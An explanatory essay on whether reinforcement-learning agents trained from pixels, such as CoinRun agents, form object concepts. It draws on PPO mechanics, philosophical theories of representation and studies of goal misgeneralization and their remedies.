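# Do reinforcement-learning agents trained from pixels learn what objects are?

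## What an agent trained from pixels receives, and what reward asks of it

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to act in ways that earn reward. Everything the agent acts on is its environment, which might be a video game, a simulated robot or a warehouse puzzle. At each time step the agent receives an observation, picks an action and gets a number, the reward. In many games the reward is zero at most steps. The designers decide what earns reward, but they don't tell the agent which actions lead to it. In much of the research since the mid-2010s, the observation is an image, roughly what a human player would see on the screen, and the agent is a neural network that uses the image to choose an action.

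Agents trained from pixels learn to collect coins, jump over saws and find their way round walls. An agent that collects a coin may see the coin and go for it, or its network may respond to something else in the picture that happened to be there whenever the reward came. These two possibilities are hard to tell apart because of what goes into the network and how reward changes it.

### One frame of CoinRun

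*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple platform game. A character starts at the far left of a level, and a single coin lies at the far right. Some of the obstacles between them move, and the character dies if it touches any obstacle. The only reward is a fixed amount for taking the coin. The level ends when the character takes the coin or dies, or after 1,000 steps.

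At each step the network receives an image 64 pixels wide and 64 high, with three numbers per pixel for red, green and blue: 12,288 numbers in all. In the version of the game that belongs to Procgen, a set of 16 games that Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) published in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, sixteen numbers come out. Fifteen are probabilities, one for each available action, and the agent draws its next action from them. The function from observations to these probabilities is the policy, or actor. The sixteenth number is the network's estimate of the reward still to come; the function that produces it is the value function, or critic. Later reward counts for slightly less, by a factor of 0.999 per step, so a coin 50 steps away is worth about 95% of its face value and a coin 500 steps away about 61%. (An optimal agent needs between 50 and 500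 steps for a level.)

None of the 12,288 numbers carries a label. A coin is a small patch of yellowish values, a saw is a different patch, and nothing marks where the saw stops and the background begins. The only help comes from the design of the convolutional network, which applies the same small filters at every position in the image. A filter that reacts to the rim of a coin will therefore react to it anywhere in the frame. Later layers combine the results over larger and larger areas. This design builds in the assumptions that nearby pixels belong together and that a pattern can turn up in different places, but no assumptions about coins or objects in general.

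The observation also contains much less information than the state, which is everything true of the environment at that moment. In CoinRun, the state includes the character's speed, the direction each enemy is walking, and the position of the coin, which is off the right edge of the picture for most of the level.

### What reward can change

Most of the agents discussed here learned by proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) set out in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. PPO is an actor-critic method, in which the training procedure judges the actor's choices against the critic's estimates. It alternates between playing the game with the current policy and adjusting the network's weights. In each round of the standard Procgen set-up, 256 copies of the game run in parallel for 256 steps, and the procedure adjusts the weights using the resulting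 65,536 frames and the actions and rewards that go with them. A full training run of 200 million steps contains about 3,050 rounds.

The adjustment starts from the critic's mistakes. For each step, PPO computes

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(o_{t+1}) - V(o_t)$$

where $r_t$ is the reward, $\gamma$ the discount of 0.999 and $V(o_t)$ the critic's estimate for the observation at time $t$. (Schulman and colleagues write $s$ for the state; an agent trained from pixels has only the observation $o$ to put in its place.) Suppose the coin is worth 10 and the critic's estimate is 7 as the character runs towards a saw. If the character hits it, the reward is 0 and there is nothing more to come, so $\delta$ is −7. If it jumps clear and the estimate rises to 8, $\delta$ is 0.999 × 8 − 7, or about +1. A weighted sum of this error and the later ones gives the advantage $\hat{A}_t$ of the action, meaning how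 much better or worse things went than the critic had forecast. With the usual weights, an action taken ten steps before the collision still takes on about 59% of the −7, whether or not it had anything to do with the collision.

PPO then makes actions with a positive advantage more probable and the others less so. Writing $\rho_t$ for the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one, the policy part of the objective is

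$$L^{CLIP} = \hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\left[\min\left(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\right)\right]$$

with $\epsilon$ typically 0.2. If the jump had a probability of 0.30 and turned out well, the objective rewards an increase up to 0.36 and nothing beyond that; if it turned out badly, it rewards a decrease down to 0.24. This takes away the incentive for large changes without strictly forbidding them, a point that *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) makes against reading the clip as a safety guarantee. When actor and critic share a network, the complete objective is

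$$L = \hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\left[L_t^{CLIP} - c_1\left(V(o_t) - V_t^{target}\right)^2 + c_2\,S[\pi](o_t)\right]$$

The middle term penalises errors in the critic's forecasts. The last term, an entropy bonus, stops the action probabilities from narrowing too early, so the agent keeps exploring.

The observation enters this formula only through the action probabilities and the value estimate. No term compares the activity inside the network with the true position of the saw. The −7 is attached to some frames and key presses, and the gradient is the only means of identifying which of the 12,288 numbers were relevant to it. Two networks that give the same probabilities and values on every training frame therefore score exactly the same, even if they work differently inside. If a coin always stands beside a wall at the end of the level, a network that reacts to the coin and a network that reacts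 to the wall can score equally well. Training gives no pressure to distinguish the two if the distinction affects neither the choice of action nor the value estimate.

The critic widens the range of things the network can learn from reward. Whether a visible coin is 20 steps away or 40 may make no difference to the right action, which is to keep running, but it changes the correct forecast, so the value error pushes the network to register the distance. A network can also contain distinctions that training never pushed it to learn. Training starts from random weights, and random filters already respond differently to different colours and edges, so a difference that never mattered for reward can pass through several layers intact. A probe, a small classifier trained to read a fact about the environment from a network's activations, might then find that fact even if the network's behaviour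 does not depend on it.

An agent can also earn some reward without seeing the game. Cobbe and colleagues measured how much by training a policy on each Procgen game with the image masked out. On CoinRun, this policy scored 5 out of a possible 10. The coin is worth 10 and is the only source of reward, so the policy finished about half of the levels. An agent's CoinRun score can therefore be evidence of vision only to the extent that it exceeds 5.

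### The games, and what varies in them

Procgen is named after procedural generation, in which a program builds each level at random so that the agent cannot succeed by memorising levels. In CoinRun a single number, the seed, fixes the whole level, including the number and type of its sections and the positions of crates and obstacles. There are $2^{32}$ possible seeds. Without this variety, agents do worse on new levels. When Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on only 100 CoinRun levels, the better of their two basic networks solved 99% of those levels but only 67% of new ones. Its success on new levels rose to 80% with 500 training levels and to 96% with 4,000. With an unlimited supply (about two million levels in the course of training), it solved 98% of both training and new levels.

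That last agent has clearly learned something more general than a set of routes. But new levels from the same generator differ only in what the generator varies. It moves the crates and chasms but always leaves the coin at the right-hand end, so even two million levels cannot distinguish "go to the coin" from "go right". Distinguishing them requires a distribution shift, a difference between the situations met in training and those met in testing. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) created one in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* by putting the coin in random places at test time, and their agents generally ran past it. The original CoinRun paper already contained a harder variant, CoinRun-Platforms, which scatters several coins at random over the level, so an agent cannot master it just by heading right.

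In the Procgen maze game, a mouse gets a reward for reaching a piece of cheese placed at random in a maze of between 3 × 3 and 25 × 25 cells. The agent normally sees the entire maze, so the difficulty is finding the route, not remembering where it has been. Langosco and colleagues also modified this game. In one version they kept the cheese in the top right corner throughout training, and in another they replaced it with a yellow diagonal line. They also adapted Heist, a Procgen maze game with keys and locks, into a game of keys and chests.

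Sokoban is a puzzle from the early 1980s in which a warehouse keeper pushes boxes onto marked squares. The keeper can't pull boxes, so a box pushed into a corner stays there, and one early mistake can make the puzzle unsolvable many moves before the player gets stuck. Researchers use it to study planning. Here too the whole board is visible, but acting well depends on where the boxes will be later, which no patch of the current image shows.

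The Arcade Learning Environment lets learning programs play dozens of commercial games for the Atari 2600 console, including Pong and Breakout. It is still the most used benchmark in reinforcement learning, according to *JAXtari* (Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues, 2026). The games have the advantage that professional designers made them for people, before any of this research, and not to suit a hypothesis about agents. But they have little of Procgen's variety. An agent meets nearly the same situations each time it plays a game, so a high score may depend heavily on memorization. Cobbe and colleagues imitated this lack of variety by training agents on Procgen levels in a fixed order. In most of the games, the agents became competent on the first several levels, but tests with the levels in random order showed that they had learned almost nothing about levels in general.

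### How raw the pixels are

Researchers nearly always process the image before the agent receives it, though papers often call the input "raw" pixels. Each processing step removes something the agent would otherwise have had to learn.

The original CoinRun is the clearest case of a game that draws hidden state variables into the image. To act well, the agent has to know how fast its character is moving, which a single still frame does not show. Stacking several successive frames into one observation can supply this information, as can a recurrent network, which carries information forward from one step to the next. Cobbe and colleagues instead painted two small squares into the upper left corner of every frame, whose shades give the character's horizontal and vertical velocity. The network still has to learn what the squares are for. Agents learned adequately with all three methods, but fastest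 with the squares. The Procgen version of CoinRun leaves out the squares, which its makers say makes the game significantly more difficult, and does not stack frames by default, so results on the two versions are not directly comparable. Other Procgen games also display state information. Jumper, for example, draws a compass showing the direction and distance of the carrot that the player must find.

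The framing also makes the task easier. CoinRun keeps the character in the centre of the picture, so the network doesn't have to locate it, and a saw's position in the frame already gives its position relative to the character.

For Atari, the usual recipe shrinks the screen to 84 × 84 pixels, turns it grey, lets the agent choose an action only every few frames, and stacks four of the processed frames into an input of 28,224 numbers. Turning the image grey makes colours of equal brightness look the same. Some Atari games draw certain objects only on alternate frames, because the console could show few moving figures at once. To stop these objects from flickering, the preprocessing for the best-known early agent took the brighter value of each pixel over two successive frames. A program can also skip the image and give the agent a list of objects with their positions and velocities, as JAXtari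 optionally does.

### Two early expectations

That early agent was the deep Q-network, or DQN, which Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2015. It used a single network to estimate the future reward of each possible action, with no separate actor. It learned to play 49 Atari games from only pixels and the game score, with the same design for every game. Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions*, a post of February 2015, explains the scale used for the results: 0 is random play and 100 is a professional games tester. Mnih and colleagues argued that an agent in a complex world has to derive efficient representations from high-dimensional input and use them to apply past experience to new situations. They saw DQN as an answer to this problem, with the expectation that reward, given enough play, would produce such representations. An efficient representation of Breakout may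 not contain a ball, however, since "efficient" here can mean no more than good enough for predicting the score.

Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2016) argued in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* that DQN lacks the knowledge of objects that people bring to a new game. Even infants expect objects to persist over time and to be solid and coherent, but DQN has to build "a visual and conceptual system from scratch" for each game. Their main example was Frostbite, in which the player hops between moving ice floes to build an igloo. DQN played for about 924 hours, almost 500 times as long as the human tester, and reached less than 10% of the human score. Two of the researchers watched an expert on video for two minutes, then matched or beat the tester within 15 to 20 minutes of practice. Lake and colleagues suggested that people manage this by working out what types of object there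 are and how they interact. They added that changing the colour or appearance of the objects would be devastating for a trained DQN.

Learning speed is only indirect evidence of whether an agent learns what objects are. An agent might learn slowly and still learn this, and the paper leaves open whether people and DQN acquire different knowledge or the same knowledge by different means. One reviewer objected that the two were not doing the same task, since the human arrives with years of experience; the authors agreed and considered this a restatement of their own point. The gap in scores was also closing when they wrote, with later variants of DQN reaching 83% and 96% of the tester's score on Frostbite. The remark about colours and appearances is more useful because it concerns what a trained agent's behaviour depends on, which anyone can check by altering the game and letting the agent play.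 Ten years later, Delfosse and colleagues describe agents with superhuman aggregate scores on Atari that frequently fail completely when someone changes how a game looks or makes it easier.

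## What would count as having a concept of an object

Before using an altered game to test whether a trained agent has a concept of a coin, it helps to define what having that concept involves. The usual term, "representation", is too loose for this. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) compares how philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists use the term. In the loosest sense, common in machine learning, any non-constant function of the input represents the input, so even a CoinRun agent with random weights represents coins.

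Philosophers of cognitive science use the word more strictly, to explain why a system succeeds or fails at something. Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes three criteria for activity in a network to represent a property of the input: the activity carries information about the property, the network uses that information for its task, and the activity can misrepresent the property. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, gives a similar list and adds that the information has to support behaviour that is robust to small changes in circumstances. Both works are about language models, but their criteria also apply to a network that plays games. Neither list covers the fact that an object continues to exist when nobody can see it, which matters for objects in particular.

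### Four conditions

Adding that point to the philosophers' criteria gives four conditions for an object concept.

| Condition | Definition | Example in CoinRun | Evidence it calls for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | A variable inside the network follows the object's presence and place across layouts | The variable changes when a coin comes into view, and shifts as the coin moves across the frame | A simple probe reads the coin's position correctly on new levels |
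| Separation from correlates | The variable still follows the object when the object loses its usual company or changes its look | It follows a coin in the middle of a level and a coin drawn in red, and ignores an end wall with no coin | Responses to the coin alone, to the wall alone and to a redrawn coin |
| Persistence | The network keeps the variable while the object is hidden | The character turns back until the coin leaves the frame, and the network still holds the coin's position | Readings of the variable, and the agent's choices, while nothing in the frame shows the coin |
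| Use | Changing the variable changes behaviour as changing the object would, for more than one purpose | Setting the variable to "coin on the left" sends the character left and also alters the critic's forecast | Interventions on the activations, compared with the effect of really moving the coin |

Detection is a matter of information. Yetman measures it by mutual information, the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

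$$I(R, z) = H(z) - H(z \mid R)$$

Here $R$ is the variable in the network, $z$ is the fact about the game, and $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If a coin is in view in one frame out of ten, the uncertainty about whether a frame shows a coin is about 0.47 bits. A unit that is active in exactly those frames removes all of that uncertainty, so $I$ is about 0.47 bits. If a unit's activity is independent of whether a coin is in view, $I = 0$.

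One problem with this measure is that the 12,288 numbers of the image already contain everything a frame can reveal about a visible coin. Similarly, the signals leaving the retina already contain the identity of the object a person is looking at, but Baker and colleagues point out that they need further processing before the rest of the brain can easily use them. Researchers therefore prefer simple probes, usually linear ones, because a complicated probe might do the recognising itself. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) connects probes with the theory that to represent something is just to carry information about it. On that theory, a successful probe is nearly enough to show representation, but on the stricter theories it shows only that one of several conditions is met.

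Separation is necessary because mutual information doesn't distinguish between two things that always occur together. If the end wall appears in exactly the same frames as the coin, every variable in the network carries the same amount of information about both. If the coins are then scattered at random, a unit that tracks the wall carries zero bits about the coin, while a unit that tracks the coin still carries 0.47 (if coins are in view as often as before). The requirement about appearance needs a limit. A person who had only seen yellow coins would probably recognise a red one by its shape, but nobody could recognise a coin with a new colour, shape and size until they had touched it and seen what happened. A fair test changes one visible feature at a time or gives the agent some experience with the new appearance.

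Many agents cannot meet the persistence condition, and no experiment is needed to show this. If a network receives one frame at a time and has no memory, its activations depend only on the present frame. They are therefore the same for two identical frames, even if a coin lies just beyond the edge in one case and no coin exists in the other. Such a network can still satisfy the other three conditions, so it seems better to report which conditions an agent meets than to give a single yes or no.

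Interventions are needed to show that a system uses information rather than merely containing it. The standard example in neuroscience is the fusiform face area, a region of the human brain that responds to faces. Electrical stimulation there makes people see something face-like, and damage there impairs face recognition but spares other visual abilities. Baker and colleagues treat these findings as the kind of evidence that shows a brain using information. Harm alone would be weak evidence, since deleting enough units from any network makes it play badly. Yetman gives the example of someone who can use a map of Toronto only to soak up spilled milk. That person uses the map but not the information in it. The change in behaviour therefore has to fit the supposed content. An edit that means "coin on the left" should send the character left even when no coin is there, which is the mistake a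 false belief about the coin would produce.

The words "for more than one purpose" exclude a unit that only triggers an action. A unit that only triggers a jump could mean "jump now" just as well as "coin". If the same unit also raises the critic's prediction of future reward, and the agent quickly learns to avoid coins once they reduce its score, "coin" describes the unit better than the name of any one action does.

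### Things that resemble a concept

A feature detector is a unit that responds to a pattern in the image, such as a yellow rim. It may satisfy detection, but what it detects is often unclear. Baker and colleagues give the example of cells in the first visual area of the brain, which respond to a bright patch next to a dark one. Such a cell might represent an edge in the image, a boundary between two objects, or a bit of texture. A yellow-rim detector also doesn't register whether there are one or two coins in view, or whether this coin is the one from a moment ago. Psychologists and philosophers use the term "sortal concept" for a concept that covers both, capturing what makes something one thing of its kind and what makes it the same thing later (Kersken et al., 2020).

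The critic's output correlates with reward. It tends to rise as the character approaches the coin, so it carries information about the coin. But it may rise just as much when the character clears the last saw, and it may fall when a chasm opens up in front of a coin that hasn't moved. Because the output reflects how well things are going, it will follow the coin only in levels where the coin is the main reason they go well.

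Having a concept also differs from having a word for it. CoinRun agents produce no words. When a probe outputs "coin", the word comes from the researcher who labelled the probe's training examples. If coin and wall always appeared together in those examples, the same probe would have been equally accurate with the label "wall".

### Criteria for animals and infants

Experimenters met the same difficulties long before deep networks, with animals that couldn't say what they had learned. In 1964 Richard Herrnstein and Donald Loveland trained pigeons with hundreds of colour photographs. Pecking a key earned food if the photograph contained a person and had no effect otherwise. The pigeons learned to tell the two kinds of picture apart. Photographs are useful because they are about as varied as what animals see in the wild, but Herbranson et al. (2017) note that it isn't always clear what a successful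 animal has learned from them.

D'Amato and Van Sant (1988), in *The Person Concept in Monkeys (Cebus apella)*, applied a stricter criterion. They trained seven capuchin monkeys to respond differently to slides with and without people, then counted only the first response to each new slide, before reward could teach the monkey anything about it. After experience with 20 to 100 examples, all seven transferred what they had learned to the new slides. Three also did well on a different collection of slides.

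First-trial transfer rules out memorising, but not a rule based on something that people in photographs have in common, such as skin colour, clothing or an upright outline, because that rule would transfer too. The CoinRun agent that solved 98% of new levels could also have followed a rule of this kind, since those levels preserved the correlations of the old ones.

Research on infants begins with objects in general, before kinds of object. Spelke (1990), in *Principles of Object Perception*, argued that infants are useful subjects because they lack models for most categories of object, so an experimenter can observe how they divide up a scene without the influence of recognition. She found that they follow four principles: objects hold together (cohesion), stay distinct from each other (boundedness), keep their shape as they move (rigidity) and do not affect each other at a distance. Spelke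 (1994) used a slightly different list (cohesion, continuity and contact), in which continuity means that a moving object traces exactly one connected path through space and time.

One of the supporting experiments, described by Spelke, von Hofsten and Kestenbaum (1989), tested infants without using words. Four-month-olds watched two surfaces move together, one above and one below a screen that hid whatever lay between them. Once the infants lost interest, the experimenters removed the screen and measured which displays regained their attention. The results suggested that the infants had seen the two separate patches as a single object, connected behind the screen, because the patches moved together. This shared motion cannot be seen in a single picture, which is why the conditions include persistence.

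Philosophers have a more demanding criterion, the generality constraint, which Gareth Evans proposed in 1982. As *The generality of particular thought* states it, someone who can think that *a* is F must also be able to think that *a* is G or H, and that *b* or *c* is F. In CoinRun, an agent that can register a coin on the left should also be able to register a coin overhead and a saw on the left. *Varieties of the Generality Constraint* (2011) reports considerable debate over what exactly the constraint should say. *The generality of particular thought* rejects the strong version in favor of a weaker one. Carruthers (2012) argues that some versions are badly motivated and that the well-motivated ones support the claim that invertebrates have concepts.

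The strong version is probably too demanding for agents that have one game, one source of reward and little to represent about a coin except its position. A weak version is already part of the four conditions, since detection requires the variable to work for many positions and use requires it to serve more than one purpose. It would also be useful to test whether the network can recombine places and kinds. A network that represented "coin on the left" and "saw on the left" separately, with no common element, would have something less general than a person has.

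### The indeterminacy argument

Suppose someone finds a variable in a CoinRun network that becomes active near the end of every training level. It might stand for the coin or for the wall beside it. There is an argument that training could never make it stand for the coin:

1. In training, the coin and the end wall always occur together.
2. Training therefore rewards a network that represents the coin and a network that represents the wall equally.
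3. What a variable represents depends on what training rewarded it for.
4. So nothing in training makes the variable a representation of the coin.

The first premise is slightly idealised. If the coin stands to the left of the wall, it scrolls into view a little earlier, which gives a network that responds to the coin a small advantage in forecasting for those few frames. The second premise holds because the training objective scores only the network's outputs. The third is the one philosophers dispute, though it is easy to miss because the argument sounds complete without it.

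It belongs to a family of views surveyed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*. On these views, what an inner state represents depends on its function, which usually depends on what evolution or learning selected it for. These views are attractive because they allow for error, since a state can fail to perform its function. If a state instead represented whatever caused it, then a state caused by crumpled paper that someone took for a cat would represent the paper too, and nobody could ever be mistaken. Harding remarks that functions are easier to specify for trained networks than for animals, because the designers write down the objective.

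The standard test case is a frog, which darts out its tongue at anything small, dark and moving. Jerry Fodor used it against all theories that base an inner state's meaning on what evolution selected it for. If we assume for simplicity that all the small, dark, moving things in the frog's habitat are flies, then snapping at flies fed its ancestors exactly as well as snapping at small, dark, moving things, so evolution can't have favoured either description over the other. But a frog that snaps at a pellet has made a mistake if its inner state means "fly", and hasn't if it means "small, dark and moving". The same ambiguity arose when Langosco and colleagues moved the coin and their agents ran past it. Either the agents were wrong about where the coin was, or they correctly found the wall, which earned them no reward.

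The usual answer to Fodor is that selection is a causal process. A heart that pumps also thumps, but only the pumping helped animals survive, so only pumping is the heart's function. This answer works when one of the two properties played no causal role in survival. In the frog's case both played a role, since the dark moving shape triggered the snap and the food kept the frog alive. The main teleological theories disagree about which of these the frog represents.

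Fred Dretske held that a state represents what it has the function of indicating. He recognized a difficulty with this in ocean bacteria that carry tiny magnets. The magnets pull them towards magnetic north, which in their waters leads down to the oxygen-free mud they need. Someone holding a bar magnet nearby can lead them up to their death. This is a misrepresentation only if the magnets' function is to indicate where oxygen is absent, rather than where magnetic north is. Dretske's solution was to require that a creature be able to learn any number of new signs of the same distant thing, so that the state could not simply represent a fixed list of signs. Barry Loewer objected that learning stops at death, which fixes the list. For a reinforcement-learning agent, the list is fixed earlier, when training stops and the designers freeze the weights.

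Ruth Millikan holds that the content of an internal state is the condition that had to hold for the part of the system using that state to succeed. Frogs got fed only when there was food in front of the tongue, so the frog's state means "frog food". By the same reasoning, the CoinRun variable means "coin", since only coins gave a reward during training. Paul Pietroski's invented creatures, the kimu, illustrate a problem with this theory. A mutation makes them enjoy the sight of red, so every morning they climb a hill to see it, which happens to keep them away from predators in the valley. On Millikan's theory, their inner state means "fewer predators this way", even though a kimu would join a crowd of those predators if someone planted a red flag among them. Millikan accepts this result, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Applied to trained agents, the theory would mean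 that an agent that heads for the end wall whether or not a coin is there still represents the coin. This may be defensible as a theory of content, but it is no use for telling apart agents that respond to different things.

Karen Neander's theory does better here. She ties content to what the system responds to, because evolution cannot have selected a sensitivity the system never had. A frog's eye isn't sensitive to nutrition, so its state means something like "small, dark and moving". Applied to CoinRun, her theory ties content to the pixels the network responds to, which an experiment can identify.

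*Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* lists more than a dozen philosophical attempts to remove the indeterminacy and considers the problem still open after thirty years. *How Frogs See the World* (2012) calls appeals to intuitions about frogs dubious and proposes an empirical test instead.

### Three replies

The first reply is that the architecture, initial weights and optimiser also shape a network, alongside reward. They favour some solutions over others, which researchers call inductive bias. A convolutional network may pick up a large straight edge sooner than a small disc, or the reverse, and reward will then strengthen its response to whichever it picked up first. So the second premise can be true even if the trained network responds to one of the two and hardly at all to the other. This shows that the outcome need not be indeterminate, but it gives no reason to expect the network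 to respond to the coin, since the bias may well favour the wall.

The reply from causal role rejects the third premise. On this view, what a variable represents depends on what it does in the current network, including what it would do in situations that never occurred in training. Yetman makes the same point about robustness, which concerns possible circumstances whether or not the system ever meets them. A trained network already has definite dispositions towards a coin without a wall, although no training frame showed one. Donald Davidson's "Swampman" thought experiment, which *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) uses against purely historical theories, also supports this view. Swampman is physically identical to an ordinary person but has no past. The equivalent here would be a network whose random initial weights happened to match those of a trained agent. It would play the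 same and give the same result on every test, yet by the third premise it would represent nothing. That seems a good reason to drop the premise for anyone who wants to explain or predict what agents do.

Nicholas Agar replies that the frog represents both: small, dark, moving food. In CoinRun, "both" could mean several things, which can be distinguished by presenting the coin and the wall separately. A variable for the coin responds to a coin alone, one for the wall responds to a wall alone, one for "coin or wall" responds to either alone, and one for "coin at the wall" responds only when the two appear together. A variable in a real network may also respond weakly to either alone and strongly to the pair, in which case a simple name for it would be misleading.

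The argument is therefore right that reward alone may not settle what an agent's variable stands for, but it is wrong about networks, because an experimenter can find out afterwards by separating the coin from the wall. In some studies, the frogs hunted cardboard cut-outs that shared only the general shape and movement of worms, which suggests that the frogs use only those features. Baker and colleagues warn that this inference fails if an unnatural stimulus sets off a different mechanism. A coin in the middle of a level is an unnatural stimulus for an agent that has never seen one there, so the result from one altered level is weak evidence, and matching results from several kinds of alteration are much stronger.

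### Whether a coin in a game is more than its picture

A sceptic might object that the distinction between a feature detector and an object concept doesn't apply in a video game. A real coin has a back, a weight and a history, but a coin in CoinRun is a sprite, a small picture that the program draws on the screen. If the coin is nothing more than that picture, an agent that detects the picture knows all there is to know about the coin.

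The objection leaves out the game's state. CoinRun stores the coin's position even while the coin is off the screen, and its rules give the reward for touching the coin at that position. The coin's appearance is separate, so a programmer can move the coin without changing how it looks, hide it behind something, or draw it as a red square that still earns 10 points. The programmer can also paint a perfect picture of a coin onto the background, where it earns nothing. Langosco and colleagues did something similar in the maze game when they replaced the cheese with a yellow line. In each case, an agent that follows the picture will behave differently from an agent that follows the object.

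Shadows are visible and they move, but they aren't objects. Van de Walle, Rubenstein and Spelke (1998) list the ways they break the rules that objects obey. Two shadows blend when they meet, and a shadow moves with a lamp it never touches. A coin painted into the background is like a shadow in that nothing happens when the character touches it. The coin in the game's state has one position at a time and takes effect when the character reaches it, which is roughly what Spelke's principles of continuity and contact require.

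Neander's account explains why an agent can use the picture to detect something without representing the picture itself. Evolution favoured eyes that respond to light because this let animals respond to the things reflecting it. It didn't favour responding to those things as a way of responding to light. Likewise, if training strengthened a response to yellow pixels, it did so because the response led to coins.

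The sceptic is right that a coin in a game has fewer properties than a real one. It can't be spent, melted or dropped, and a concept of it need only cover the distinctions the game's rules make. Games can also break Spelke's principles, for instance by letting things vanish or pass through each other, so an agent with a good concept of the objects in one game might have a poor concept of those in another.

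## The coin and what accompanies it: which feature of the goal the agent follows

The simplest way to find out whether an agent follows the coin or the wall beside it is to move the coin. Langosco and colleagues did this with agents trained with PPO for 200 million steps on 100,000 generated levels. The agents' network had no memory and received one frame at a time. When the coin was at a random place within reach, the agents still got over the obstacles, but they ran past the coin to the end of the level. Agents trained from different random seeds did the same.

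Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization: after a distribution shift, the agent remains competent but pursues something other than the rewarded goal. An agent that fell into the first chasm would also score badly, but that would be a failure of capability. To make the distinction exact, they compare two explanations of a trajectory $\tau$, the sequence of states and actions in one episode. It may come from an agent pursuing some reward function $R$, or from a "device" $d$, meaning a fixed rule for reacting to observations:

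$$p_{agt}(\tau)=\sum_R p(\tau\mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{dev}(\tau)=\sum_d p(\tau\mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

Here $\eta$ is the prior probability of each reward function or device. A policy misgeneralizes its goal if its test reward is low and $p_{agt}$ is larger than $p_{dev}$ on average. The definition was tested on artificial paths through a 20 × 20 grid. A path that led straight to where the goal used to be had a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed, compared with 0.07 for a path that wandered at random until it met a memorised route.

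This calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments, so in CoinRun the label is based on how competent the play looks. "Go right" is also a very simple goal. A device that kept pressing right and occasionally jumped would follow a similar path, and the trained agent looks more purposeful mainly because it avoids hazards.

### Coins taken by accident

An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it sometimes, so Langosco and colleagues worked out how often an agent would collect an invisible coin. Even the agent trained with the coin always at the end missed the coin less often than this baseline. They report the difference in one sentence and do not pursue it. If the baseline policy was otherwise the same as the trained one, seeing the coin must have had some small influence on where the character went. If the policies also differed in other ways, such as how often they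 survived long enough to reach the coin, the gap might have nothing to do with seeing it.

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the experiment with 50,000 test levels and a cruder baseline. Their trained agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels. A blind policy that cycled at random between moving right, jumping right and moving right and down got it in 55.50%. Chance can't explain a gap of 3.6 percentage points over so many levels, but the trained agent's longer survival can, since the blind policy does nothing to avoid monsters or lava. The researchers also show an episode in which the trained agent jumps up and down against the right-hand wall indefinitely, with the coin in view behind it. With nothing else left to do, an agent with even a weak tendency to approach coins should have turned round.

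The two baselines differ, so the results are hard to compare directly. The results are consistent with some of these agents having a slight tendency to move towards the coin, but not with a policy that uses the coin's position to decide where to go.

### What "go right" costs in training

If every training level has the coin at the end, "go right" and "get the coin" earn the same reward, which is where the indeterminacy argument starts. A simple sum shows what changes when a share $r$ of the training levels has the coin in a random place. Suppose that the coin is worth 10, that both policies always survive, and that "go right" touches a randomly placed coin by accident with probability $b$. "Get the coin" then earns 10 on every level. "Go right" earns 10 on the ordinary levels and an average of $10b$ on the others, so its loss per level is

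$$10 - \left[10(1-r) + 10rb\right] = 10r(1-b)$$

With $r = 0.02$ and $b = 0.4$, the loss is 0.12, or 1.2% of the available reward. If $b$ were the 55.5% that Armstrong and colleagues measured for their blind policy, the loss would be 0.09.

When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in only 2% of the training levels, their agents missed the moved coin far less often at test time, and more randomisation helped further. The length of training may partly explain this. If a level takes about 200 steps, a run of 200 million steps contains a million attempts, about 20,000 of them with a moved coin. The learning signal is also concentrated on the relevant frames. When the character bumps into a coin halfway through a level, the reward exceeds the critic's prediction, so PPO reinforces the preceding actions, and many of the frames in which the agent took those actions show a coin.

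Other games need more than 2%. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) first prove a general version of the CoinRun calculation. They scale returns to lie between 0 and 1, write $\alpha$ for the share of training levels on which pursuing the proxy can reduce true reward, and assume that training may stop at any policy whose average return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best. If $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, at least one policy that pursues the proxy perfectly is within that margin. The CoinRun calculation shows why, because "go right" loses a fraction $r(1-b)$ of the maximum return, which is never more than $r$. The theorem shows only that training can end at such a policy. Whether it does depends on which policies the network finds easily, and the theorem makes no assumption about that.

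They then trained agents on three maze games, with values of $\alpha$ from 0.001% to 10%. In one game the cheese was usually in the top left corner, and in another it usually lay on a dish. The third was a version of Keys and Chests. With ordinary training, about 10% of levels had to be unusual to prevent goal misgeneralization in the corner game and in Keys and Chests, but only about 1% in the dish game. So the 2% figure is specific to CoinRun, and even there the threshold is unknown, because Langosco and colleagues tested no share between zero and 2%. The maze agents observed grids of true-or-false values rather than images and still followed proxies, so difficulty in picking out the goal from pixels can't be the whole cause of goal misgeneralization.

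Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose to remedy this by changing which levels the agent trains on. Regret is the difference between the best possible return on a level and the return the agent gets. An agent that always heads for the corner has zero regret when the cheese is there and high regret when it is elsewhere. A second procedure, the adversary, searches for levels with high regret, and the agent trains on those more often. In theory, if the agent's worst-case regret is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum, its return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible on any mixture of the levels. In the experiments, all the regret-based methods solved the corner game at $\alpha = 1\%$, where ordinary training failed. The most advanced version worked in all three games at every positive $\alpha$ tested, but it had access to the true maximum return of each level. In Keys and Chests, the same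 method with an estimated maximum did worse than ordinary training.

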